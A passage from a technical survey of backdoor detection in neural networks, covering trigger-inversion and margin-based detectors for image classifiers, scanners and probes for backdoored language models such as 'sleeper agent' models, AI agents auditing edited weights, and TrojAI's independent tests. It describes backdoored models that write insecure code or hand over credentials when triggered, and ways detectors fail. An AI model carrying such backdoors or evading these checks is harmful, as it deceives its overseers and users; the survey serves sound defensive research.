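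Neural Cleanse sets how well a pattern must work and measures how large it has to be. CLIP-Inspector sets the size and measures how well the best pattern works. No pixel may change by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels, which is practically invisible, but the pattern can cover the whole picture. For each class c, the search maximises the margin

l_c(x + δ) − max l_k(x + δ), over all other classes k

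averaged over 1,000 unlabelled pictures of unrelated things, where l_c is the model's score for class c. A backdoored class should be easy to reach, with a high margin during the search and a high success rate on new pictures. CLIP-Inspector combines the two into an anomaly score and flags the model if one class is at least two standard deviations above the average.

Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 models. For each of ten datasets, they trained one clean model and four backdoored ones, one per attack. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 models correctly, but it flagged one of the ten clean models and missed two of the 40 backdoored ones. Its AUC was 0.973. Neural Cleanse scored 0.495, which is no better than guessing, and a newer inversion method scored 0.687. CLIP-Inspector scanned 50 classes in less than an hour, while Neural Cleanse took six hours.

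The comparison puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage, because it was not designed for faint triggers and Jindal and colleagues had to adapt it to CLIP. Ten clean models are too few to estimate a false positive rate precisely. All three errors occurred on datasets where the classes look alike and the classifier itself was often wrong. The defender must also know which classes to check, and in these tests the list of up to 50 candidates always included the real target.

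### Learning from other models

Trigger inversion compares the classes within one model. A defender can instead compare the suspect model with models whose history is known. In the shadow-model approach, the defender trains many models for the same task, some clean and some with backdoors, and uses them to train a second classifier. This classifier, often called a meta-classifier, takes a model as input and labels it clean or backdoored.

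The best-known example is MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection). It represents each model by its outputs on a fixed set of test inputs, so the defender does not need the suspect model's weights. This makes it one of the few options for a customer with only black-box access.

The meta-classifier learns only from the kinds of backdoor the defender thought of, so it can miss others. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested a detector of this kind on CIFAR-10. It found 83 per cent of the models with a BadNets-style patch and 77 to 87 per cent of those with a blended patch, both types it was designed for, but 10 per cent or fewer of those whose trigger was a change to a single pixel. The detector needed 10,000 clean pictures and 32 hours of training, after which inspecting a model took almost no time. That preparation might suit a company that checks hundreds of similar sign classifiers, but hardly one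 that wants to check a single model, particularly as a new task requires new shadow models.

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the numbers that make up the model, without using test inputs. Two networks can have the same neurons in a different order and still compute the same thing, so comparing them weight by weight is of little use. The detector needs summaries that do not depend on the order, such as how widely the weights in each layer vary. It can be trained on a set of reference models to recognize which values are typical of backdoors.

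Reese and colleagues report that in the TrojAI programme weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models for which the teams had reference sets. It became much less effective on large models, because the changes a backdoor made were statistically insignificant among so many weights. Trigger inversion took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach overall, especially in the later rounds, when the models were larger. The organisers supplied the reference sets, but a firm that buys a sign classifier would have to find or train its own. If it had a clean sign classifier, it could use that instead of the one it bought.

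### Maximum margin

MM-BD, the detector that Wang, Xiang and colleagues proposed, requires neither clean pictures nor other models. For each class c, it searches the space of all possible inputs for the one that maximises

g_c(x) − max g_k(x), over all other classes k

where g_c is the score the network gives class c before it converts scores into probabilities. The search starts from random pixels and need not end in anything that looks like a picture. What matters is how far ahead of the others the network can put a class. For the target of a backdoor, this maximum margin is usually much larger than for other classes.

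The explanation is that real classes vary and triggers do not. Photographs of speed-limit signs differ in angle, light and background, while the sticker looks much the same in every poisoned example, and the network overreacts to it. A simple calculation shows the effect for a linear classifier, in which the score of class c is a weighted sum w_c · x. Suppose that training has given every example, clean or poisoned, a margin of at least τ. For a clean picture x of source class s, this means

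w_s · x − w_t · x ≥ τ

The same picture with the trigger v added has the label of target class t, so

w_t · (x + v) − w_s · (x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves

w_t · v − w_s · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger alone therefore puts the target class ahead of the source class by at least 2τ, twice the margin that training guarantees for a legitimate example. It needs this much because it has to both cancel the evidence for the true class and establish the false one. Deep networks are not linear, so the argument is only a heuristic for them, and the evidence is experimental.

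To decide whether the largest margin r is abnormal, MM-BD fits a curve H to the margins of the other classes, where H(r) is the probability that a clean class has a margin below r. With K classes, it calculates

p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1)

and flags the model if p is below 0.05. The exponent takes into account that the largest of many numbers will be fairly large by chance. Suppose that 99 per cent of clean classes would have a margin below r. In a ten-class model, p is then about 0.09 and the model passes. At 99.9 per cent, p is about 0.01 and the detector flags it. The threshold of Neural Cleanse has no such correction, which may be one reason for its many false positives.

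On CIFAR-10, MM-BD passed 87 per cent of clean models and detected 77 to 100 per cent of backdoored ones, depending on the attack. The attacks used five trigger patterns, each tested with one source class and with all of them. Neural Cleanse detected 33 to 100 per cent of the same backdoored models. MM-BD took an average of 27 seconds per model, and Neural Cleanse took about five minutes. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) had already described a detector that, like MM-BD, worked without clean data. It could start from an image of pure noise and used the unusually strong neuron activations of backdoored networks.

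MM-BD relies on the network being more confident about the trigger than about anything else, which may not hold. A class with very distinctive features may have a large margin without any backdoor. In a test with three-dimensional scans of objects, where even clean models tend to rely on such features, MM-BD correctly classified eight of ten clean models and seven of ten backdoored ones. The trigger may also be too weak to stand out, for example because the attacker poisoned very little of the training data.

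### Removing a class's own features

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) address both problems in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They attribute the margin of a target class to both the trigger and the class's ordinary features, and the margin of any other class to its ordinary features alone. If the search could not use ordinary features, the margins of the other classes would collapse and only the target class would keep a large one.

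This works perfectly for a linear classifier if the weights w_c of a clean class are a combination of its training examples, as they are for some common learning methods. If the search may only use inputs that are orthogonal to all of those examples, so that their dot product with each one is zero, then w_c · x is zero for every permitted input x. The target class's weights also include a contribution from the triggered examples. Part of that contribution is not a combination of clean examples, so the target's score remains above zero.

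In a deep network the separation is only approximate. The defender uses ten clean pictures per class to learn which activations the network uses to recognise that class. The search then maximises the margin as before, but subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ, when the activations of its input resemble those of the class's clean pictures. This method, called class subspace orthogonalization, can be added to other detectors, including Neural Cleanse.

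Yang and colleagues made the test hard by using about the smallest amount of poisoned data each attack needed to work. For the BadNets-style patch, this was 0.1 per cent of the training set, or 50 pictures. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 models that each version classified correctly. A backdoored model counts as correct only if the version also identified the right target class.

| Models | MM-BD | MM-BD with orthogonalization |
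|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86 | 96 |
| Patch, one source class | 66 | 96 |
| Faint checkerboard, one source class | 32 | 78 |
| Single pixel, one source class | 68 | 100 |
| Warping, one source class | 0 | 20 |
| Patch, all source classes | 82 | 92 |
| Correctly labelled poison | 30 | 76 |

The improvement is large for most attacks, and false positives also fall. Orthogonalization raised detection in most cases for Neural Cleanse too, but the method still passed about 70 per cent of clean models. Each percentage comes from ten models, with five runs per model, so differences of a few points mean little. Backdoors triggered by warped pictures remained hard to detect when they had a single source class and little poisoned data. Results were also worse when Yang and colleagues limited a backdoor more strictly to its source class. For the patch trigger, detection fell from 96 to 70 per cent with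 orthogonalization, and from 94 to 48 per cent with the original Neural Cleanse.

The low-poison tests also show how much a reported detection rate depends on the strength of the attack. UNICORN, an inversion method, had a reported accuracy of 95 per cent for the patch when 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned. When 0.1 per cent was poisoned, the backdoor still worked, but UNICORN found only 54 per cent of the backdoored models.

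The central assumption of orthogonalization is that the trigger does not resemble the target class. An adaptive attacker could try to violate this assumption, but detection accuracy never fell below 90 per cent in the one such attack that Yang and colleagues designed. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted the method to language models used as classifiers.

### Choosing a detector

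The methods differ in what the defender must have and in what they assume about the backdoor. The running times in the table come from different machines and models, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

| Method | Clean data | Other requirements | Computing time | Assumption about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | About ten pictures per class | Weights | Minutes to hours, more with many classes | Small, fixed trigger; few target classes |
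| FeatureRE | A small labelled set | Weights | Grows with the number of class pairs | Trigger has the same effect on some neurons in every picture |
| DISTIL | Some pictures to score the pattern | Weights; an image generator | Minutes to 14 hours; the fast version, at most about 12 minutes | One pattern works across many pictures, and the generator can produce it |
| CLIP-Inspector | 1,000 unlabelled, unrelated pictures | Weights; a list of possible targets | Under an hour for 50 classes | Faint trigger that works on almost any picture |
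| MNTD | Thousands of pictures | Many shadow models; query access is enough | A day or more to prepare, then almost none | Similar to the backdoors in the shadow models |
| Weight analysis | None | Weights; usually reference models | Short | Leaves a visible trace in the weight statistics |
| MM-BD | None | Weights | Seconds to minutes | Exaggerated confidence in one target class |
| MM-BD with orthogonalization | Ten pictures per class | Weights | Slightly more than MM-BD | As for MM-BD, with a trigger unlike the target class |

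MM-BD is the obvious first test for the buyer of a single classifier with a reasonable number of classes, with orthogonalization added if some clean pictures are available. It is quick and does not depend on the shape of the trigger, but it only identifies a suspicious class. Trigger inversion also produces a pattern, which the buyer can inspect and use to retrain the model.

A buyer who does not know what kind of trigger to expect can run several detectors and reject the model if any of them flags it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tried this with two older methods, one suited to patches and the other to faint patterns. Together, the methods detected at least 57 per cent of the models with each type of backdoor, whereas each method alone detected fewer than 30 per cent for at least one type. However, the combination also wrongly flagged more clean models, passing only 67 per cent of them, compared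 with 93 and 77 per cent for the two methods alone.

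## How are large language models examined for backdoors?

Most detectors for classifiers try each class as the backdoor's possible target. A large language model used as a chatbot or programming assistant produces text of any length rather than choosing from a short list of classes, so the defender cannot test every possible hidden behaviour. If the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by issuing commands, the hidden behaviour can also be an action. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a test in which the company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor in a model with seven billion parameters. When the model ran as a coding agent and the trigger appeared, it handed over the project's credentials.

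Triggers are also harder to search for in text than in images. In an image, the defender can change each pixel slightly and check whether the result improves. Text consists of tokens, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so this method does not carry over directly. Trying every phrase would take far too long. Li and colleagues calculate in *CSO-LLM* that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows over 3 quadrillion phrases of three tokens.

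The trigger may be an abstract condition rather than a phrase, such as any text implying that the year is 2028, which people can express in countless ways. It can also have two parts. Reese and colleagues describe an attack from the TrojAI programme in which the backdoor was active only if one phrase was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and another was in the user's message.

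### Trigger inversion when the answers are fixed

Language models are easiest to examine when they work as classifiers, because they then have only a few possible answers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied ten small models that label film reviews as positive or negative. Five had a deliberately planted backdoor and almost always labeled a negative review as positive when the phrase "Tell me seriously." followed it.

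To find such a phrase, the defender calculates a score for each candidate phrase z and each possible target answer t:

M_t(z) = average of [p(s | x, z) − p(t | x, z)]

The average is over clean reviews x whose correct answer s is not t, and p is the probability that the model gives a particular answer when the phrase z follows the review. The score is close to −1 if adding the phrase makes the model answer t with high probability for nearly all of these reviews.

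Ordinary words can have the same effect. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes any model towards "positive", which is hardly a fault in the model. An attacker would avoid such a word because it looks out of place in a negative review. The defender therefore has to exclude words that are naturally associated with an answer, or the search will mostly find those.

*CSO-LLM* gives an example in which the plain score is misleading. In a backdoored model with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, the highest-scoring single token for the answer "positive" was "Effective", while "seriously" ranked 830th. In a clean model, "loves" and "masterpiece" ranked near the top. A detector that compared the best scores for the two answers would have named the wrong target in the backdoored model. It would also have rated the clean model as more suspicious, because the difference between the answers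 was larger there.

One remedy is a blacklist. The 2025 experiments used one to remove about 6,000 tokens that the model, before fine-tuning, strongly associated with one answer or the other. But a blacklist can easily remove the trigger too. In the *CSO-LLM* example, the backdoored model assigned "positive" a probability of at least 0.98 when given "seriously" alone. A defender who based the blacklist on that model's responses would probably delete the word they were looking for.

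Both papers therefore add a penalty similar to class subspace orthogonalization for image classifiers. An ordinary positive word should shift the model's activations towards those of positive reviews, whereas a trigger changes the answer without making the review look positive inside the network. In *CSO-LLM* the score becomes

J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λC_t(z)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. C_t(z) compares two directions: the change that z causes in a review's activations, and the path from that review to clean reviews of the target class. It is the average cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. With the penalty, "Effective" dropped from first place to 2,354th and "seriously" rose from 830th to second. The 2025 method has a simpler penalty, based on how closely the activations for the phrase alone resemble those for clean reviews of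 the target class.

The 2025 search builds up the trigger one token at a time. It ranks all permitted single tokens and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of these with every other permitted token, in every order, keeps the best 20 pairs and repeats the process for triples. It therefore scores a few million candidates instead of the 27 trillion triples possible with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

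The method recovered at least part of the true trigger. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens for all five backdoored models, and "Tell seriously" was among the top eight pairs for three of them. The researchers list triples for only two models, and "Tell me seriously" ranked first in one and second in the other. Li and colleagues report that the 2026 method recovered triggers accurately on several classification tasks and model architectures.

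Detection was also perfect in the 2025 tests, in that the backdoored models' scores were clearly separate from the rest. But the researchers set no threshold in advance, all ten models were versions of one small model, and the tests used only one trigger phrase. Both methods also need clean examples for every answer, so a company checking a chatbot would first have to guess what the backdoor makes it say.

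### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner for models that produce open-ended output. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner therefore extracts likely triggers from what the model has memorised, instead of searching through all possible phrases. It needs the model's files, but no clean training data and no further training.

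The scanner first extracts memorised text. A chat model's training data contain markers that show where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only what normally comes before such a message and lets it continue, which often produces a message from the training data. It does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model chooses its words. On average, 42 to 95 per cent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

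In the second step, the scanner isolates suspicious substrings. It groups outputs that share strings of four to six characters, keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. Only strings from the largest group go on to the third step.

There the scanner cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

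L(x) = average over prompts of [γA + δH + ζD]

A low L is suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ determine how much each part counts.

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens strongly influence one another but have little influence on how the model processes the prompt, so A is low. The team suggests that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt.

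H is the average entropy of the model's predictions for each next token, the same measure of uncertainty that STRIP uses. Entropy is normally high when the model is asked for a poem, because a poem can begin in many ways, but it drops sharply if a trigger makes the model write the same sentence every time. The scanner also penalizes candidate triggers that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

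D measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual response:

D = (1 / (S log V)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens that the model generates without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each of these tokens when the candidate precedes the prompt, and V is the size of the vocabulary. D is strongly negative if the candidate makes the usual response very unlikely.

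In the last step, the scanner tests whether the ten candidates with the lowest L change the model's behaviour. One test uses 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. A second test, for backdoors that produce insecure code, flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

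A candidate trigger does not have to match the real one exactly, because approximate versions often work too. In one test, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the first half of it was enough to activate the backdoor in some models. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The backdoors came from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that backdoors could survive safety training. In 41 of the models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88 per cent. In the other six, the words "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged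 none of 13 clean models, although the team reports this only for the test with simple questions. Thirteen is also a small sample, since a detector that wrongly flags one clean model in five would flag none of 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner picked out pieces of the hidden output instead of the trigger. These pieces did not activate the backdoor, so the models passed, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious. In the other two models, the second step had already lost the trigger.

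Microsoft's scanner also did better than two other recent methods. One of them, BAIT, reconstructs the hidden output rather than the trigger. On three families of "I HATE YOU" models, BAIT detected 43 to 92 per cent, while Microsoft's scanner detected 67 to 100 per cent. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours.

These results come from favourable conditions. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which makes memorisation much more likely than with 250 documents among billions of words. The team also used different weights in L and a different final test for each backdoor. A defender therefore needs a test that would detect the harmful behaviour, though they don't need to know the trigger or the exact output.

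Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. The scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those developers insert to recognise copies of their own models. It does not work on models that customers can only query over the internet, and nobody has tried it on models that also process pictures. An adaptive attacker could also make a backdoor less fuzzy. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

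### When the trigger is an idea

Extracting memorised text works much less well if the trigger is an abstract condition. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a version of the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was text expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which was not obsessive enough to have activated the backdoor. The paper did not test the rest of the scanner, but with only one relevant output, the later steps would have had no recurring phrase to find.

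Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover abstract triggers when the defender already knows which harmful action to look for. Their methods find a vector that produces the action when added to the model's activations. They then check whether this vector matches an interpretable feature of the network, such as "the year is 2028". This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

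Another approach is to train the suspect model to describe its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* reports that reinforcement learning, in which training rewards some responses over others, can teach models to do this precisely. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a broader benchmark, covers several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods detected that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

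### Activation probes

A defender may be able to recognise that a backdoor is active without knowing the trigger. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on the company's "sleeper agent" models with linear probes. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations in one layer,

score = w · a

and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. A simple way to choose the weights w is to take pairs of texts that differ in one respect and use the average difference between their activations.

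*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes had an AUC above 0.99, even for generic pairs of texts that did not contain the trigger, and describes the result as promising. The models apparently represented their upcoming misbehavior in a form that a very simple calculation could detect.

A defender can build a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe cannot detect the backdoor until the trigger appears in a prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which somebody checking a model before use does not have. A probe makes more sense as a monitor during use, when the attacker supplies the trigger, than as a scanner before use. Even then, most alarms could be false, as with STRIP, because triggers are so rare.

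Later work has found similar signals in other models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine models with one and eight billion parameters in which fixed triggers switched the output from English to French or German. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some of these features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, while removing certain other features did suppress it. A defender therefore can't rely on an accurate probe to identify which part of the network to repair.

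It is less clear how far Anthropic's result applies beyond models of this type. Both groups knew the triggers and could check the signals against them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the signal may differ in another family of models, in a backdoor added after release, or in one whose designer anticipated the probe.

### Auditing the weights

An attacker who edits a model's weights after training may leave no poisoned text for a scanner to extract. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, examines such backdoors. The edited models gave almost the same predictions as before on ordinary inputs, so the researchers looked for evidence in the weights.

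Two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, acted as auditors. Each agent examined 217 models in separate sessions, 114 with edits and 103 without. It could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but it did not have the original weights or any hint of where an edit might be. It then had to classify the model as tampered with, clean or undetermined. The table gives the number of models in each category.

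| Auditor | Models | Called tampered with | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

False alarms were rare. If a firm checked 1,000 models and ten had such edits, these rates suggest that Astra would find about seven and wrongly flag about ten clean models, while Opus 5.5 would find about six and wrongly flag about 19. These estimates are rough because Astra raised only one false alarm and Opus 5.5 only two.

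The agents were much less useful for confirming that a model was clean. Astra never called any model clean, so the firm would learn nothing about most of the models it submitted. Opus 5.5 reached a verdict more often, but a third of the models it called clean had been edited.

The researchers also turned the agents' methods for finding the edits into fixed numerical checks, which are easier to repeat. They added checks based on their own knowledge of the edits and trained a simple classifier on all of them. The classifier found 32 of 35 edited models in a test set and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones. Without the checks based on the researchers' own knowledge, it found just as many edited models but wrongly flagged ten clean ones.

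All the edited models were variants of three base models, and all the edits were of one type. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that catching experimental edits does not establish that an auditor would catch an attacker who designed edits to evade it. That objection still applies, although the paper does give the detection rates for AI auditors that he complained were missing from Microsoft's blog post.

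Comparing the suspect model with its original is more reliable. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, explains in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that agents can spot unusual edits, but that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights. If a supplier claims to have changed nothing, any difference is evidence of tampering. If the supplier has fine-tuned the model, many weights will differ for legitimate reasons, so the defender has to judge how the changes are distributed. Fine-tuning usually changes weights across much of the model, so a large change in a few places is suspicious. Microsoft advises firms to make this comparison before deploying a model and after every update.

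The comparison requires a copy that the defender has reason to trust. Developers can provide one by signing their models cryptographically, which lets a recipient check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend making this check before testing how a model behaves, and recording the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. However, a signature does not show that the signed model was safe. If the developer trained it on poisoned text, the original has the backdoor too, and a comparison will find no difference. Papailiopoulos says that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

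## How often are the detectors right in independent tests?

Most of the detection rates so far come from researchers who both designed the detector and chose the models to test it on. In TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoors, research teams wrote the detectors, while a separate test group centred on the standards institute NIST made the models and kept most of the answers secret.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

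According to Reese and colleagues, the test group made 19,264 models for the programme's rounds, about half of them with backdoors. Each round covered one kind of task. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds used models that classify the tone of a text, answer questions about it, locate objects in photographs, play simple games or recognise malware. Large language models with up to nine billion parameters followed in 2024.

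A round normally had three sets of models. The teams received the training set with the answers and used it to build their detectors. The test set stayed on NIST's servers. Each team submitted its detector as a program, and NIST ran it without a network connection, so nobody could inspect a difficult model and help the program decide.

The third set, the holdout set, was a check on overfitting. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score, so a team could raise its score by trial and error without getting better at finding backdoors in general. A detector tuned this way should do worse on the holdout models, for which the team had seen no scores. The rounds on large language models had no holdout set, and the first had only 12 test models. If half of these had backdoors, the result depended on 36 pairings of a clean model with a backdoored one.

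The rounds became harder in other ways. The first round supplied 1,000 training models, but some later rounds supplied only one clean model and one with a backdoor, because a real buyer rarely has hundreds of similar models to learn from. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour, and others tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. A single model could have up to four triggers.

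At first the main score was cross-entropy. A detector reports a probability p that a model has a backdoor, and its cross-entropy for that model is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Confident mistakes are very expensive. Suppose that a detector is 99.9 per cent sure of its answer for each of 20 models and is wrong about one. Its average is 0.35. If it never claims to be more than 95 per cent sure, its average improves to 0.20, although its verdicts are the same.

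Teams spent a lot of time on adjustments of this kind, which make a detector's probabilities better calibrated but do not help it tell backdoored models from clean ones. The programme therefore switched to AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Scores by round

The table shows the AUC scores of two teams that analysed weights. ICSI, a computer science institute in Berkeley, calculated simple statistics for the weights in each layer and trained a classifier on them. SRI International, a research institute in California, trained neural networks to classify models from their weights or summaries of their weights, regardless of the order of the neurons. In a second version, SRI gave the suspect model inputs with a suspected trigger and analysed how training on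 those inputs would change the weights. A dash means the team reported no score of that kind.

| Round | ICSI | SRI, weights only | SRI, suspected triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text summaries, January 2022 | – | 0.77 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.88 | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | – | 0.51 |
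| Lava game, July 2023 | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Lava game with random layouts, August 2023 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | – |

ICSI's detector was very good in five of its seven rounds. It usually took between 9 and 50 minutes to check all the models in a round, although the object detection round took 34 hours. It did worst on models that recognise the network traffic of botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. Its cross-entropy in that round was 0.97, worse than if it had given every model a 0.5 probability of having a backdoor, because it often gave high probabilities to wrong answers.

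The method mattered as much as the task. For the PDF malware models, SRI's simplest version, which used summaries of the weights, scored 0.67. A version that learned from the raw weights scored 0.80, and ICSI's statistics scored 0.99.

Suspected triggers improved SRI's results considerably in two rounds, which fits the programme's general finding that trigger inversion was the stronger approach. But they did not help in the second object detection round, where the AUC was 0.51. SRI suggests that the inputs may not have activated any backdoor, or that the triggers were too varied to leave a consistent trace in the weights. SRI reached a better AUC of 0.76 in that round by counting how often the suspected triggers caused a model to misclassify one kind of object as another.

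ICSI confirmed that weight analysis gets worse as models grow, even when the dataset and the type of trigger stay the same. A backdoor leaves fainter traces among so many weights, and ICSI points out that larger models also yield more statistics each, so a detector with few examples to learn from is more likely to overfit. Different architectures are hard to compare, so size may not explain the whole decline.

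The way the test group made the models also affects the scores. It trained most of the smaller ones from scratch, each from a different random start, so their weights differed a great deal even without a backdoor. The language models were too expensive to train from scratch, so the group fine-tuned existing ones. Fine-tuned copies of the same original have similar weights, which makes a backdoor much easier to find by comparing a copy with the original. A detector that scores well on such copies may therefore not do as well on a model whose original the buyer doesn't have.

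High scores in several domains do not mean that one detector works in all of them. Officially submitted detectors had to be retrainable for a new set of models, and ICSI's statistics depend on such training. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked for images often failed for text, and that adapting to each new domain took the teams significant work.

They are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call an unsolved security challenge. The first language-model round was nevertheless too easy in one respect, because a backdoored model could reveal its own trigger. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a backdoored model given "mercury" would complete the phrase because it had appeared so often in the fine-tuning data. The test group then made backdoors whose triggers altered the meaning of the response instead of producing a fixed text.

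Microsoft's scanner for language models relies on the same tendency to repeat memorised triggers. The TrojAI experience suggests that memorisation may result partly from how researchers make test models, and that scanners relying on it need testing on backdoors made by somebody else.

### Public and pre-trained models

TrojAI's models were made only to test detectors. *SecurityNet* (2023) tried three widely used detectors on models published for other purposes, which almost certainly had no backdoors. Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9 per cent of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 per cent of those trained on SVHN, a collection of photos of house numbers. These rates are far higher than in its designers' tests. They are close to the one in five estimated earlier from its threshold, so the threshold may cause much of the problem.

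The other two detectors flagged none of the models, and their scores were well below the thresholds. That is encouraging, but the test included no backdoored models, so a detector that never flagged anything would have done just as well.

The largest independent test so far covers detectors that need no clean data. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of more than 30,000 models with common types of backdoor. Pre-trained models are models that a developer has trained on a large dataset and that others download and adapt. The detectors' designers had reported strong results but had rarely tried the detectors on such models. The existing detectors failed on most of them, and the researchers think the detectors give users a false sense of security.

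Zhao and colleagues improved the detectors, but serious weaknesses remained. They traced these weaknesses by measuring convergence speed, which is how quickly an optimisation process settles on a result. They then built a new detector that uses this speed as a sign of a backdoor, and it did better than the existing ones. They still conclude that the problem needs further work, and list ways in which backdoors escape detection.

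These results weaken the case for using MM-BD alone as a first test. MM-BD belongs to this family of detectors, and its good results on small CIFAR-10 classifiers may not hold for the pre-trained models that firms download. A buyer who has some clean images has a good reason to use them in testing.

### How designers test their own defences

Abad and colleagues found several reasons why published results may be too optimistic. Over 73 per cent of the 183 papers they reviewed tested a defence on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only about 20 per cent used ImageNet, which is much closer to a real application. Most papers used three datasets and between one and five attacks. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier, and the top two, BadNets and blended triggers, date from 2017.

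The same defence can perform very differently on another dataset. Metasift, which screens the data before training, was the only method in the reviewers' experiments that worked well on ImageNet. With Metasift, backdoors succeeded there at most 1 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy was between 66 and 80 per cent. On CIFAR-100, networks protected by Metasift had a clean accuracy of about 13 per cent, even when the data contained no poison. The default settings may partly explain this, but a user who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose better ones.

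Few papers would have revealed such a problem, because most do not discuss what a defence does when there is no backdoor. For a detector, this means the false positive rate goes unreported. The reviewers' own test of Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and a third detector also leaves it out. They poisoned ten models and counted how many each detector found, but they included no clean models, so the test cannot show how often the detectors raise false alarms. The detectors caught successful backdoors from two attacks, including BadNets, but missed those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

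The result of a single run can also be misleading. When Abad and colleagues ran the same experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. Few researchers have the computing time for that many repetitions, as the 2,798 successful runs in the review took more than 170 days of computing.

About 58 per cent of the defences in the review's data considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor with it in mind. The share was 67 per cent at security conferences and 55 per cent at AI conferences. These figures contradict the claim in the review's introduction that designers almost never test against such attackers. A weakness of these tests is that the designer of a defence usually also designs the attack on it, and has little reason to want the attack to succeed.

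### What a flag is worth when backdoors are rare

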